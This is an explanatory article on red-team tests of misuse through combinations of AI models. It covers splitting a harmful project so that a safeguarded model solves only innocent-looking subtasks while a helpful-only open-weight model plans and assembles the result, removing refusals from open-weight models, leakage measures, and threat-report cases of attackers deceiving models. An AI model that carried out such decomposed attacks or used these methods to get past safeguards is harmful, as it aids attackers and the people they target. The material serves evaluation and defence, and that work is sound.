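# Red-team evaluations of misuse through combinations of AI models

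## What a multi-model misuse test is and why it is needed

A misuse evaluation tests whether someone could use an AI model to do serious deliberate harm, such as breaking into computer systems or working towards a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, usually on that model alone. A multi-model misuse test examines several models together, because a real attacker can open accounts with more than one company, download other models for free, and split a harmful project so that each model gets only the part it can do and will not refuse.

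Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, begin with a small example of this, in which the task was to write a script for attacking a web application. A weak model that anyone can download wrote code that did not work, and a much more capable commercial model refused. The researchers then gave the capable model only ordinary programming exercises on related subjects, which it solved, and the weak model used those solutions to finish the attack script. They did this without tricking the capable model or getting past its defences.

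A pipeline is a sequence of steps in which two or more models, and possibly tools or people, work towards one final task. Each model in the pipeline is a component. Decomposition means splitting the task into subtasks that can go to separate models. The portfolio is the set of models the simulated attacker may use, including any that turn out not to help.

In a multi-model misuse test, the attacker controls the whole pipeline, so there is no honest user to protect and the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any component. Security research on legitimate multi-agent systems covers a different case, in which an honest company or user is in charge and a planted instruction or corrupted agent makes another agent cause harm. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), for example, measures how often a red team gets an agent to complete a malicious objective and, separately, how well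 the agent does its user's work when nobody is attacking it.

### How a test of one model works

The two most important defences are refusal training and filters. Refusal training adjusts a model during development so that it declines harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute, lists both, along with monitoring for misuse and limits on users who attempt it. A capable model with such defences is called a safeguarded model.

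Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), run the model on private hardware and modify it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an attacker can then switch off the external filters and monitoring, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. Removing the safeguards leaves the attacker with a helpful-only model, meaning one that answers every request because its safeguards were removed or never added.

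A pre-release test runs roughly as NIST's draft describes. Evaluators first write down who the attacker is, which chain of tasks leads to the harm, and where in that chain the model might help. They then give the model tasks from the chain, or safe stand-ins, and score what it can do. They begin with quick automated questions and move to slower, more realistic trials if the results are worrying or inconclusive. To avoid underrating the model, they tune its prompts, train it further, and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps.

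Evaluators score the safeguards after they score capability. A red team, a group of people who act as attackers to find flaws, tries to reach a fixed goal despite the refusals and filters. Real attackers may have more time or skill than the red team, so NIST suggests compensating for this, for instance by giving the team extra access or an easier version of the task.

Any such score depends on the budget for one attempt, which includes calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money and human time. Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred better represent what a given attacker can sustain, and the choice can change the test's conclusion. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in five tries and about 63% in a hundred.

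Some evaluators also run trials with people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial design in which non-experts draw up a plan. One group has the model from the start, one never has it, and one works without it on the first day and revises the plan with its help on the second. This allows evaluators to measure how much the model helps people start a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one. The design still compares having a model with not having it.

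Developers use thresholds to turn the results into decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a narrower release once a model reaches it. Zhang counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind in April 2026. A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two such arguments for misuse, one that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and the other that the safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level.

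### Where the inference breaks

According to NIST's draft, weak performance on one subtask can be a strong indication that a model will do poorly at the longer task that includes it. This argument from inability is sound for a model working alone, since the longer task fails if any subtask fails. But if another model, a search engine or the attacker's own skill can make up for the tested model's failure at a subtask, that failure is very little evidence about whether the attacker's project will succeed.

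The argument from safeguards has a different weakness. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts write a representative set of harmful requests, red-team members try to get the model to fulfil them, and the evidence is a set of curves relating the time each member spent to the number of requests fulfilled. This is a sensible way to measure how hard it is to get a harmful answer from the model. But an attacker who gives the model only innocent tasks never gets a harmful answer, so the curves do not capture this kind of misuse, however useful the innocent work is to the attacker.

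An ordinary test provides evidence that a model, by itself, will not carry out a particular task for an attacker with a particular budget. A release decision requires evidence that making the model available will not help any attacker with that budget get much further. The first claim does not establish the second, because an attacker who cannot get the whole harmful product from the model may still get something useful from it.

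An attacker can get around a model's refusals by combining models only under certain conditions. The project has to split into pieces, at least some of which look innocent alone. Some of those innocent pieces have to be too hard for the weak model, or the attacker would not need the capable one. The attacker also needs something else that can do the rest and won't refuse, and the pieces have to fit back together within the budget. If the hard step is plainly harmful and no other model can do it, a refusal at that step still stops the attacker, and the single-model test remains informative. Jones and colleagues think that many harmful tasks do consist of hard, benign parts and easy, malicious ones. Their evidence concerns code, images and tweets, with models from 2024 or earlier, and I would not assume that the pattern carries over to weapons.

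Attackers may have easier options than combining models. Jones and colleagues concede that better tricks for defeating the capable model's refusals might have beaten combination on some of their tasks. But they reply that combination needs no such tricks, so it would still work even if developers made refusals impossible to defeat. That seems right, and it matters more as models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of such harm, the case for release rests on safeguards. The attacker in the opening example had to work with this kind of model, which was highly capable but refused harmful requests.

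Another objection is that the innocent work is available elsewhere, as it often is. Evaluators already allow for this. NIST recommends measuring a model's risk against the tools that attackers have, including existing models. That comparison treats an existing model as a substitute for the new one, which makes the new model look less dangerous. But an attacker can also use the two together, which makes the new model more dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and other AI models belong among those rungs. Yet the phrases Zhang collected from developers' policies describe attackers in terms of things like education, skill, money and time, and none mentions which other models the attacker has.

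Unlike a single-model result, a multi-model result can also go out of date because another developer releases a new model, even if the tested model hasn't changed. Each new model can be combined with all the existing ones, and one of these combinations may enable misuse that earlier ones did not. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

### Uplift, composition gain and marginal contribution

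Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success over a stated baseline, such as web search or a weaker model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-team reports for rarely including such a baseline, so readers can't tell how much the attacker could have done without the model. Composition gain is a pipeline's success rate minus that of the best single component with the same budget. Marginal contribution is a portfolio's success rate with a given model minus its success rate without that model.

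These can differ by a lot. As an example with invented numbers and a fixed budget, suppose an attacker with only web search succeeds in 5% of attempts. The portfolio holds a weak helpful-only model, an older safeguarded model, and a new safeguarded model that its developer is about to release. The weak model does best alone, at 12%, because the other two nearly always refuse. The weak and new models together reach 40%, and adding the older one does not raise the rate. Without the new model, the attacker's best option is to pair the weak model with the older one, which reaches 34%.

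| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift over web search | 40% − 5% | 35 points |
| Composition gain | 40% − 12% | 28 points |
| Marginal contribution of the new model | 40% − 34% | 6 points |

A tester who ran the three models separately would have reported at most 12% and missed the 28 points. But attributing all 35 points of uplift to the new model would overstate what its release adds, because the attacker could already reach 34% without it.

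The 6 points understate what the two safeguarded models contribute together, though. By the same calculation, the older model's marginal contribution is now zero, since the attacker does just as well without it. Without both models, however, the attacker's success rate falls from 40% to 12%. Two developers could each truthfully report that their own model adds little, even though the two models together account for 28 points.

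Vaccaro and colleagues use ratios instead of differences. Their uplift ratio for these numbers would be 40 divided by 5, or 8. When the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a capability the attacker did not have before. They also define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of a person with AI by that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Composition gain applies the same idea to a team of models. With real data, all of these figures come from a limited number of attempts, so testers have to estimate the error on each.

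### What the tester has to settle

Designers of a multi-model misuse test have to decide which models the attacker has, how to split the task, what scaffold joins the pieces, and how large a budget to allow. A test that leaves out a model the attacker would obviously use can miss misuse that the combination makes possible, just as a single-model test can. An unlimited budget can make the test overstate what the models contribute, because expert red-teamers with enough time may do the hard parts themselves.

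A pipeline may succeed because it combines models, because one strong model in it could have done the whole task alone, or because splitting the task helps even when a single model does every part. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran their decompositions with one model in every role, as a single-model decomposition control.

A developer can respond to the test result by delaying its own model, restricting access to it or changing its safeguards, but it has no control over the pipeline's other components. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. How much a pipeline's success should count against the newest component depends on what the attacker could do without that component and on what the developer can still change.

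## Formal models of an attacker who uses several models

Jones and colleagues base their experiments on a short mathematical model of the attacker, which shows what a test plan must specify. The attacker has a set of AI models, M. Each model m turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A function r scores each output, with r(o) = 1 if the output meets the attacker's goal and r(o) = 0 if it does not.

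The attack proceeds in turns. At turn n the attacker holds a transcript τ, which lists every earlier model, prompt and output:

τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}

The attacker's strategy is a function a, which takes the models, the transcript and the goal and returns the next prompt and the model to send it to:

a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The chosen model produces oₙ. If r(oₙ) = 1, the attacker wins. Otherwise the attacker takes another turn, and the attack fails after N unsuccessful turns.

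The attack script described earlier takes five turns to produce. The weak model proposes three harmless programming exercises at turn 1, and the capable model solves them at turns 2 to 4. At turn 5 the weak model writes the script with the solutions in its prompt. Only the fifth output can score 1. The capable model's developer can see only turns 2 to 4, because the attacker runs the weak model privately. In the published version of their paper, Jones and colleagues call this a core challenge for defenders.

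If M contains only one model, or copies of one model, the attacker chooses only the prompt, and the formula describes single-model misuse with up to N attempts. This case includes an attacker who splits the task and gives every part to the same model.

If the attacker always used the best strategy that the budget allows, neither composition gain nor marginal contribution could be negative, because the attacker can ignore an extra model. A red team tries only a few strategies, though, so its measurements of both can be negative. When a pipeline does worse than its best component, the likely explanation is a poor strategy or noise, so testers shouldn't take this as evidence that the combination is safe.

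Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself, whether because it lacks the ability or because it refuses. They considered, but did not adopt, a definition of a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious outputs. Under that definition, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it corrects harmful text, while a new model that always refused would be safe even if it made today's open-weight models far more dangerous. They conclude that it is more useful to treat safety as a property of all the available models together.

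### Why the attacker must be bounded

An attacker who can already write the harmful output can paste it into a prompt and ask any model to copy it, and the copy scores 1. By this standard, every model that can repeat text enables misuse, and combining models adds nothing. The test is therefore meaningful only if there is something the attacker can't do without help.

Jones and colleagues describe two settings in which this holds. The first is automation, where a person has to specify a single strategy in advance and then let it run. For example, someone who could write one attack script by hand might still want a pipeline that writes thousands. The second is a task beyond human ability, which the person could not do alone however long they worked. The experiments mainly concern automation, although some of the tasks would be hard for most people.

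The settings call for different controls. To test automation, evaluators should fix the prompts and software before the run and prevent anyone from intervening when an attempt is failing. To test tasks beyond the attacker's ability, they need evidence that the attacker fails without the models. Many worries about weapons concern novices, who fail at tasks that experts do routinely. The argument still applies to novices if "beyond human ability" is replaced with "beyond this person's ability", but evaluators then have to state in the test plan what the person knows.

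### From symbols to a test plan

| Symbol | Meaning | What the plan has to state |
|---|---|---|
| M | Available models | Exact versions, active safeguards, and how the attacker gets access |
| a | Strategy | Who or what splits the task, and what a person may do during the run |
| τ | Transcript | What each step passes to the next, and what evaluators record |
| r | Success | The scoring rule, who applies it, and whether the attacker can consult it |
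| N | Number of turns | The limit on calls, along with limits on tokens, money and human time |

The transcript row can determine which models are usable. Jones and colleagues left the Llama 2 models out of their hacking-script experiment because the capable models' solutions did not fit into the prompts.

The scoring rule also rests on an unstated assumption that the attacker always knows when it has succeeded, since the strategy takes r as an input. This is realistic for code, which an attacker can run, but much less realistic where checking the result takes expertise or a laboratory. One success in a hundred tries is far less useful to an attacker who can't tell which try succeeded.

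A plan for longer tasks has to extend the formal model in a few ways. The function r is defined on a single output, but a long cyberattack succeeds by changing a computer system, so evaluators would have to score the state of that system. A call to an expensive commercial model counts the same toward N as a call to a small private one. M stays fixed, although a real provider may notice the attacker and close the account halfway through.

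### Why checking one output at a time is not enough

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reached the problem from the defender's side. They define a filter as a function that leaves a text alone if it belongs to a permitted set P and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They then observe that a harmful text w can consist of permitted pieces:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

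Here the e's are the pieces and S is the structure that joins them. If the attacker requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can confirm that each piece belongs to P, but it has no access to the other pieces or to S.

Suppose a filter must keep a four-digit code secret but permits any answer containing a single digit. Four permitted answers reveal the code. Judging each digit more strictly wouldn't help, because each is harmless on its own.

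A developer could catch some attacks by reviewing a user's whole history instead of single answers. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a revised version of the paper, that the attacker can split the attack across separate accounts or publicly available models. Then no single company holds the full transcript.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker still has to know S and which pieces to ask for. Their counterexample is a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. It can supply every piece of every harmful text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. They therefore think the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

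*LLM Censorship* also contains two impossibility results that are easy to read too much into. One applies Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, so, as the authors say, it does not strictly apply to real computers. The other result assumes that a model can apply any reversible encoding a user requests, and that the filter can't know which encodings the user can undo. Any innocent-looking output might then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

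That second conclusion follows only if the filter requires certainty. A filter that uses probabilities can still pass a soup recipe, because the recipe is almost certainly just a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues say in *Position* that they studied worst cases and that it is unclear whether the safety community wants guarantees at all. The argument from separate pieces matters more for multi-model testing, because it requires no encoding and no unusual ability from the model.

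### Measuring what the attacker learns

Each letter and each digit is harmless on its own, but the attacker learns something new from the digits. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measure this difference in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They contrast a security adversary, who wins by making the model produce a forbidden output, with an inferential adversary, who wins by learning the answer to a forbidden question from whatever the model does output.

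Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after questioning the safeguarded model:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

The logarithm alone would give a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same score as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying the natural logarithm by the final probability gives the first rise a score of about 1.98 and the second about 0.02. The second score makes sense because that attacker still knows very little.

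In their experiments, the attacker is a small language model answering multiple-choice questions, so the researchers can directly read the probability it gives each answer. The score is a form of uplift, measured against the small model alone. It is harder to use for open-ended work such as writing a program, which has no short list of answers to assign probabilities to. A yes-or-no scoring rule is more practical for such work.

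Evaluators who score answers separately can badly underestimate leakage, as the four-digit code shows. The attacker starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the code. Learning one digit raises this to 1 in 1,000, for a leakage of about 0.0023. Four such scores add up to about 0.009. But learning all four digits raises the probability to 1, for a leakage of 9.2, which is a thousand times the sum. Evaluators therefore have to score the attacker's knowledge at the end of the pipeline.

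Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a defence limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε, the expected leakage from k answers is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. The term is zero when, for instance, every answer follows deterministically from one true fact. This is consistent with the code example because the theorem concerns an average over the answers the attacker might receive. Averaged over all possible codes, each digit leaks 2.3 and the four leak 9.2. Evaluators cannot use the theorem to add up measured scores for one particular code.

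The bound also shows why guaranteeing a limit on leakage makes the model less useful. To keep total leakage below a limit over k answers, the defence must hold each answer to roughly the limit divided by k. The simplest defence in the paper returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. If ε is the leakage allowed per answer, t is the smaller of 1 and ε divided by the worst leakage that any prompt could cause. If the worst case is 2 and the developer allows 0.1 for one answer, t is 5%, and the model keeps 5% of its usefulness for everyone whose prompts go through the defence. If the same 0.1 has to cover ten answers, t falls to 0.5%.

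Other defences could do better than random silence, but a more general theorem limits them too. Under this theorem, the amount an honest user can learn is at most the sum of three quantities: ε, how much of the user's question would remain open to someone who knew the answer to the harmful question, and how far the response pushes the attacker towards permitted beliefs. A user with an unrelated question therefore loses little, but a user whose question the harmful knowledge would fully settle can gain almost nothing beyond ε unless the response also steers the attacker towards a permitted answer. The defences therefore mainly restrict legitimate work close to the dangerous subject, such as defensive security.

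These theorems cover an attacker who asks one safeguarded model many questions. The theory can account for a second model through the attacker's starting beliefs, since someone who has already consulted another model begins better informed. The guarantee holds only for the starting beliefs that the developer included in the worst-case calculation, so it could fail if the developer left out attackers who have other models. Several developers would also have to share one limit on leaked information. If three developers each allowed the full amount on their own model, and the leaks simply added up, the attacker could obtain three times as much as any of them intended.

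These formal models support the claim that permitted outputs can add up to a forbidden result, and that judging each output separately can't rule this out. They also give evaluators a vocabulary and a list of things to specify. They don't estimate how often people split real harmful projects this way or how much extra effort the splitting takes. A bound on information is also not a bound on harm, since a person may know the right answer and be unable to act on it.

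### Ways of splitting the task

The attacker's strategy can take very different forms, and each assumes different skills. In manual decomposition, as Jones and colleagues call it, a person divides the task between the capable model and the weak one, and so supplies the structure S. If that person is an expert, a novice using the same models might do much worse.

Automated decomposition gives the job to the weak model, as in the five-turn example, where the capable model's solutions serve only as worked examples. The weak model learns from these solutions rather than assembling them, so the final output need not contain any of the capable model's text, and w = S(e₁, …, eₙ) describes the strategy poorly. The strategy requires little of the person, but the weak model has to think of useful exercises and then generalise from the answers.

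An adaptive strategy chooses later questions based on earlier answers. In each round of Glukhov and colleagues' algorithm, the attacker's model writes several subquestions, extracts the relevant information from the replies, and reads its accumulated notes before writing the next batch. They used two rounds of three questions. Jones and colleagues' formal model allows adaptive strategies, since the strategy takes the transcript as an input, but their experiments follow a fixed sequence and they leave adaptive agents to future work. If an attack with a fixed sequence fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that an attacker who can change course after a bad answer would also fail.

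The attacker can also use one model's outputs to train another. The formal model holds M constant, but this training changes it, so a test plan needs a training stage before turn 1 and has to count that stage's queries and computing against the budget. After the training, the attacker may no longer need the safeguarded model, so closing their account at that point might not stop them.

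## Choosing the attacker's models from observed misuse and capability gaps

A test plan has to fill the set M with models that a realistic attacker would use together. The best public evidence about such combinations comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they have caught and banned. Several reports document attackers who used more than one model, or who split their work into innocent-looking requests. But each company mainly sees activity on its own service, so it can rarely tell what another company's model contributed.

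### What the threat reports document

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that passed work from one model to another. The operators had ChatGPT write a script for a propaganda video, cut the script into two-sentence pieces, and had ChatGPT turn each piece into a prompt, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which service made the videos. The operators seem to have wanted a second model to generate video, and nothing suggests they were getting around a refusal.

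OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and improve malware. The group looked into automating more of this work with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but OpenAI does not know whether the group did so.

In a third case, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), this suggests that the actor used both companies' tools. The dates fit equally well with an actor who lost one account and moved to another provider. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published what it found.

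A refusal may also fail to stop a project that has other resources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, which OpenAI could not confirm. The planning might have come from another model or from the hundreds of staff the user described.

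Anthropic reported the best-documented case of decomposition, which involved only one company's model. In September 2025, it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

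Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, where one model filled every role, as in the single-model control that Jones and colleagues ran. The group may also have used other models. The campaign is strong evidence that attackers can automate decomposition and use it against real targets, but it is not evidence that mixing models helps. It is also unclear how much splitting the tasks helped, because the group lied to Claude about who was asking and why.

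The group ran everything through one provider, Anthropic, which eventually detected the sustained activity and banned the accounts. If the group had spread the tasks over several providers, each would have seen less of the activity. The attackers also had to check Claude's output, because it overstated findings and sometimes included invented data.

A second model can do some of that checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and related organisations in spring 2026 and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist ran a team of AI agents whose jobs included vetting findings from different AI models. This is direct evidence of a pipeline with several models, but not of a composition gain, because nobody knows how the hacktivist would have done with Claude alone.

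The hacktivist ran the campaign on stolen API keys, credentials that let software call a model at the key owner's expense. Another group in Anthropic's report broke into an AI vendor's systems, took its keys for several providers' models, and switched its attacks to those keys. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that an attacker has an account with only one company, or that high prices keep the best models out of reach.

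Google can see somewhat more than a company that sees only its own model's traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on use of its Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, whose investigators may find traces of any company's AI tools at a victim's site. Still, one of Google's published examples again involves one model doing many jobs, with a suspected China-linked actor using Gemini at several stages of a single intrusion campaign.

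### How much the reports can support

These cases show that attackers do such things, but not how often. Anthropic says that it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, and that they aren't typical misuse. A harmless-looking request gives a provider little reason to investigate, and a privately run model leaves no record with any provider, so the reports probably undercount pipelines that pair a safeguarded model with an open-weight one.

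Evidence of observed misuse can also overstate how much the models help attackers. Some of it is what users told a chatbot about their own work, and they may have been boasting. Where companies could assess the benefit, it was often modest. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for building blocks after it refused direct requests, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the developer any ability that public sources could not have provided.

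Evaluators can reasonably use threat reports to choose a minimum set of attacker models and tools. They need a good reason to leave out any kind that attackers have used, but a model's absence from the reports is a poor reason to exclude it. For example, Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, between December 2025 and August 2026. The models' stronger safeguards, attackers' habits, or gaps in detection may explain this. A red team that dropped these models would be assuming that the safeguards work, which is part of what it is supposed to test.

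Red teams can also use the reports to choose a scaffold. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now stand out by how they orchestrate AI rather than by technical skill. Some of the groups in its 2026 report used agent frameworks that anyone can download. A red team that only types requests into chat windows would be less well equipped than these attackers.

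### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability tests are more useful than threat reports for deciding how capable the open-weight model should be, because providers don't see private use. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models (those outsiders can reach only through a service the developer controls) released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

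AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

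AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model can stall if it lacks hacking skill or if it can't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they looked. It warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results, so a biology test needs its own estimate.

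Other evidence on the gap is less precise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that put the general lag at 6 to 12 months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks. This finding is a reason to take the biology gap seriously, but it is second-hand, and "a few months" is too vague to base a test plan on.

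SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. An attacker would therefore have had no safeguards to remove from GLM-5.2 for those tasks.

Where an open-weight model does have safeguards, an attacker can switch off the filters and train away the refusals, as Zhang pointed out. Casper and colleagues add that even training for a harmless purpose can undo refusals. Thousands of modified text models with disabled safeguards already exist, so an attacker may not have to remove the safeguards themselves.

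Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Some of the resulting models knew much less about it, but another attempt at filtering had little effect. Modifying a model can also damage its other abilities. Evaluators should therefore measure the helpful-only version they use rather than rely on scores for the original.

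The capability gap between an open-weight model and a safeguarded one is partly what makes combining them useful, because an attacker whose open-weight model could do everything wouldn't need the safeguarded one. But if the open-weight model were far behind, it might be unable to split the task or combine the results. An open-weight model that is a few months behind could handle most steps and send the few that are too hard to the safeguarded model.

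It also means that a portfolio goes out of date within months. When AISI published its estimate, it had already named the next model it planned to test, Kimi K3, whose weights were due within weeks. A test that takes three months to plan and run could easily finish with an open-weight model that attackers have stopped using. Evaluators should date the portfolio and retest when new models are released.

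### Which models to include

The portfolio should include the strongest safeguarded models the attacker could access from several developers, because they differ in what they can do and in what they refuse. Evaluators should rank these models by their performance on the innocent subtasks, because a benchmark of harmful tasks mostly measures a well-defended model's refusals. As SaferAI's experience with Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates, such a benchmark reveals little about how useful the model would be to someone who asks only harmless questions.

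**Helpful-only versions of the strongest open-weight models** can take the roles that a safeguarded model would refuse, such as splitting the project or assembling the result. Two or three are worth including, because a model's rank can depend on the length of the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the longer network simulation.

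**An older, cheap model** can handle the many routine steps in a long project, and an attacker who runs thousands of attempts will care about the price. An old open-weight model also stays available after newer ones replace it, so it helps show what attackers could do before the latest releases.

**The attacker's toolkit should include specialised tools where the domain uses them.** The espionage group relied on standard security programs, and the propagandists needed a video generator. A cyber test without scanners or a propaganda test without image and video models would understate what attackers can do. In fields with less public evidence of misuse, such as biology, evaluators will need domain experts to identify which tools matter.

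How far to push each choice depends on whether the portfolio is meant to represent typical attackers or the worst case.

| Part of the test | Typical portfolio | Worst-case portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded models | Those in recent misuse cases | The strongest that outsiders can reach |
| Open-weight models | Popular ones, as people commonly run them | The strongest, in helpful-only form |
| Scaffold | A public agent framework | One that experts have tuned for the task |
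| Choice of pipelines | A few, fixed in advance from observed cases | A search over many combinations |
| Decision it serves | What to monitor and which defences to fix first | Whether to release a model, and under what safeguards |

If a typical pipeline succeeds, people may already be causing harm this way, and the provider should act quickly. If it fails, that is weak evidence for releasing a new model, because a more capable attacker could do better and others could copy the method. If even a worst-case pipeline fails, the evidence for release is much stronger. If it succeeds, the test doesn't show how many people could assemble such a pipeline, so it is of little use for predicting how much misuse to expect.

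Even a worst-case portfolio for testing ordinary misuse can reasonably leave out models that no outsider can use. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report, for example, tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Evaluators can study theft by insiders or states separately.

A worst-case portfolio should allow for open-weight models that will appear while the test result is still in use. Suppose a developer wants a cyber result to hold for three months. If open-weight models keep trailing closed models by 4 to 7 months, the best open-weight models in three months will resemble closed models that are now 1 to 4 months old. If the developer has a helpful-only version of its own model from that time, it could use that as a stand-in. This is only a rough guide, since AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the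 large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

### Searching the combinations

Even a small set of models produces more pipelines than anyone can test properly. Suppose a pipeline has three roles: splitting the task, solving the hard subtasks, and assembling the result. With 8 models, each of which can fill more than one role, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 assignments. If the red team also tries 4 ways of splitting the task and 3 scaffolds, the total is 512 × 4 × 3 = 6,144 pipelines.

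One run of AISI's network simulation, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 a run, trying each of the 6,144 pipelines once on one such task would cost about $522,000. Running each pipeline 10 times, as AISI generally did with each model, would cost about $5.2 million.

Most of these pipelines aren't worth trying. A model that refuses harmful requests can't openly plan a harmful project, and a weak model is a poor choice for the hard subtasks. If the red team picks the 3 most suitable models for each role, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments remain, and the total falls to 27 × 4 × 3 = 324 pipelines. Running each one once, at $85 per run, would cost about $27,500.

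This shortcut can accidentally remove the single-model controls. If the red team chooses three helpful-only models for splitting and assembling, and three safeguarded models for solving, no model appears in every role, so the team has to add the single-model decompositions back. With 8 models, 4 decompositions and 3 scaffolds, this adds 96 pipelines, for a total of 420.

The red team can then work in two stages, screening and confirmation. It might first try each of the 324 mixed pipelines once on each of 5 short tasks (1,620 attempts) and keep the best 10. It would then run those 10 pipelines five times on each of 40 new tasks (2,000 attempts). The total of 3,620 attempts is under 6% of the 64,800 needed to run all 324 pipelines through the confirmation stage.

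Screening on only five tasks will miss some good pipelines. One that succeeds 40% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing all five. Using ten tasks cuts that chance to 0.6% but requires another 1,620 attempts. Giving credit for partial progress would also help, much as AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. A pipeline that nearly succeeds would then rank above one that never gets started.

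Screening on short tasks can also favour the wrong pipelines. DeepSeek V4-Pro would have looked like a strong candidate on AISI's short tasks but a much weaker one in the simulation. If the final test involves a long project, the screening stage should include at least one long task. The red team could also keep the best pipeline for each open-weight model, even if some fall outside the top 10.

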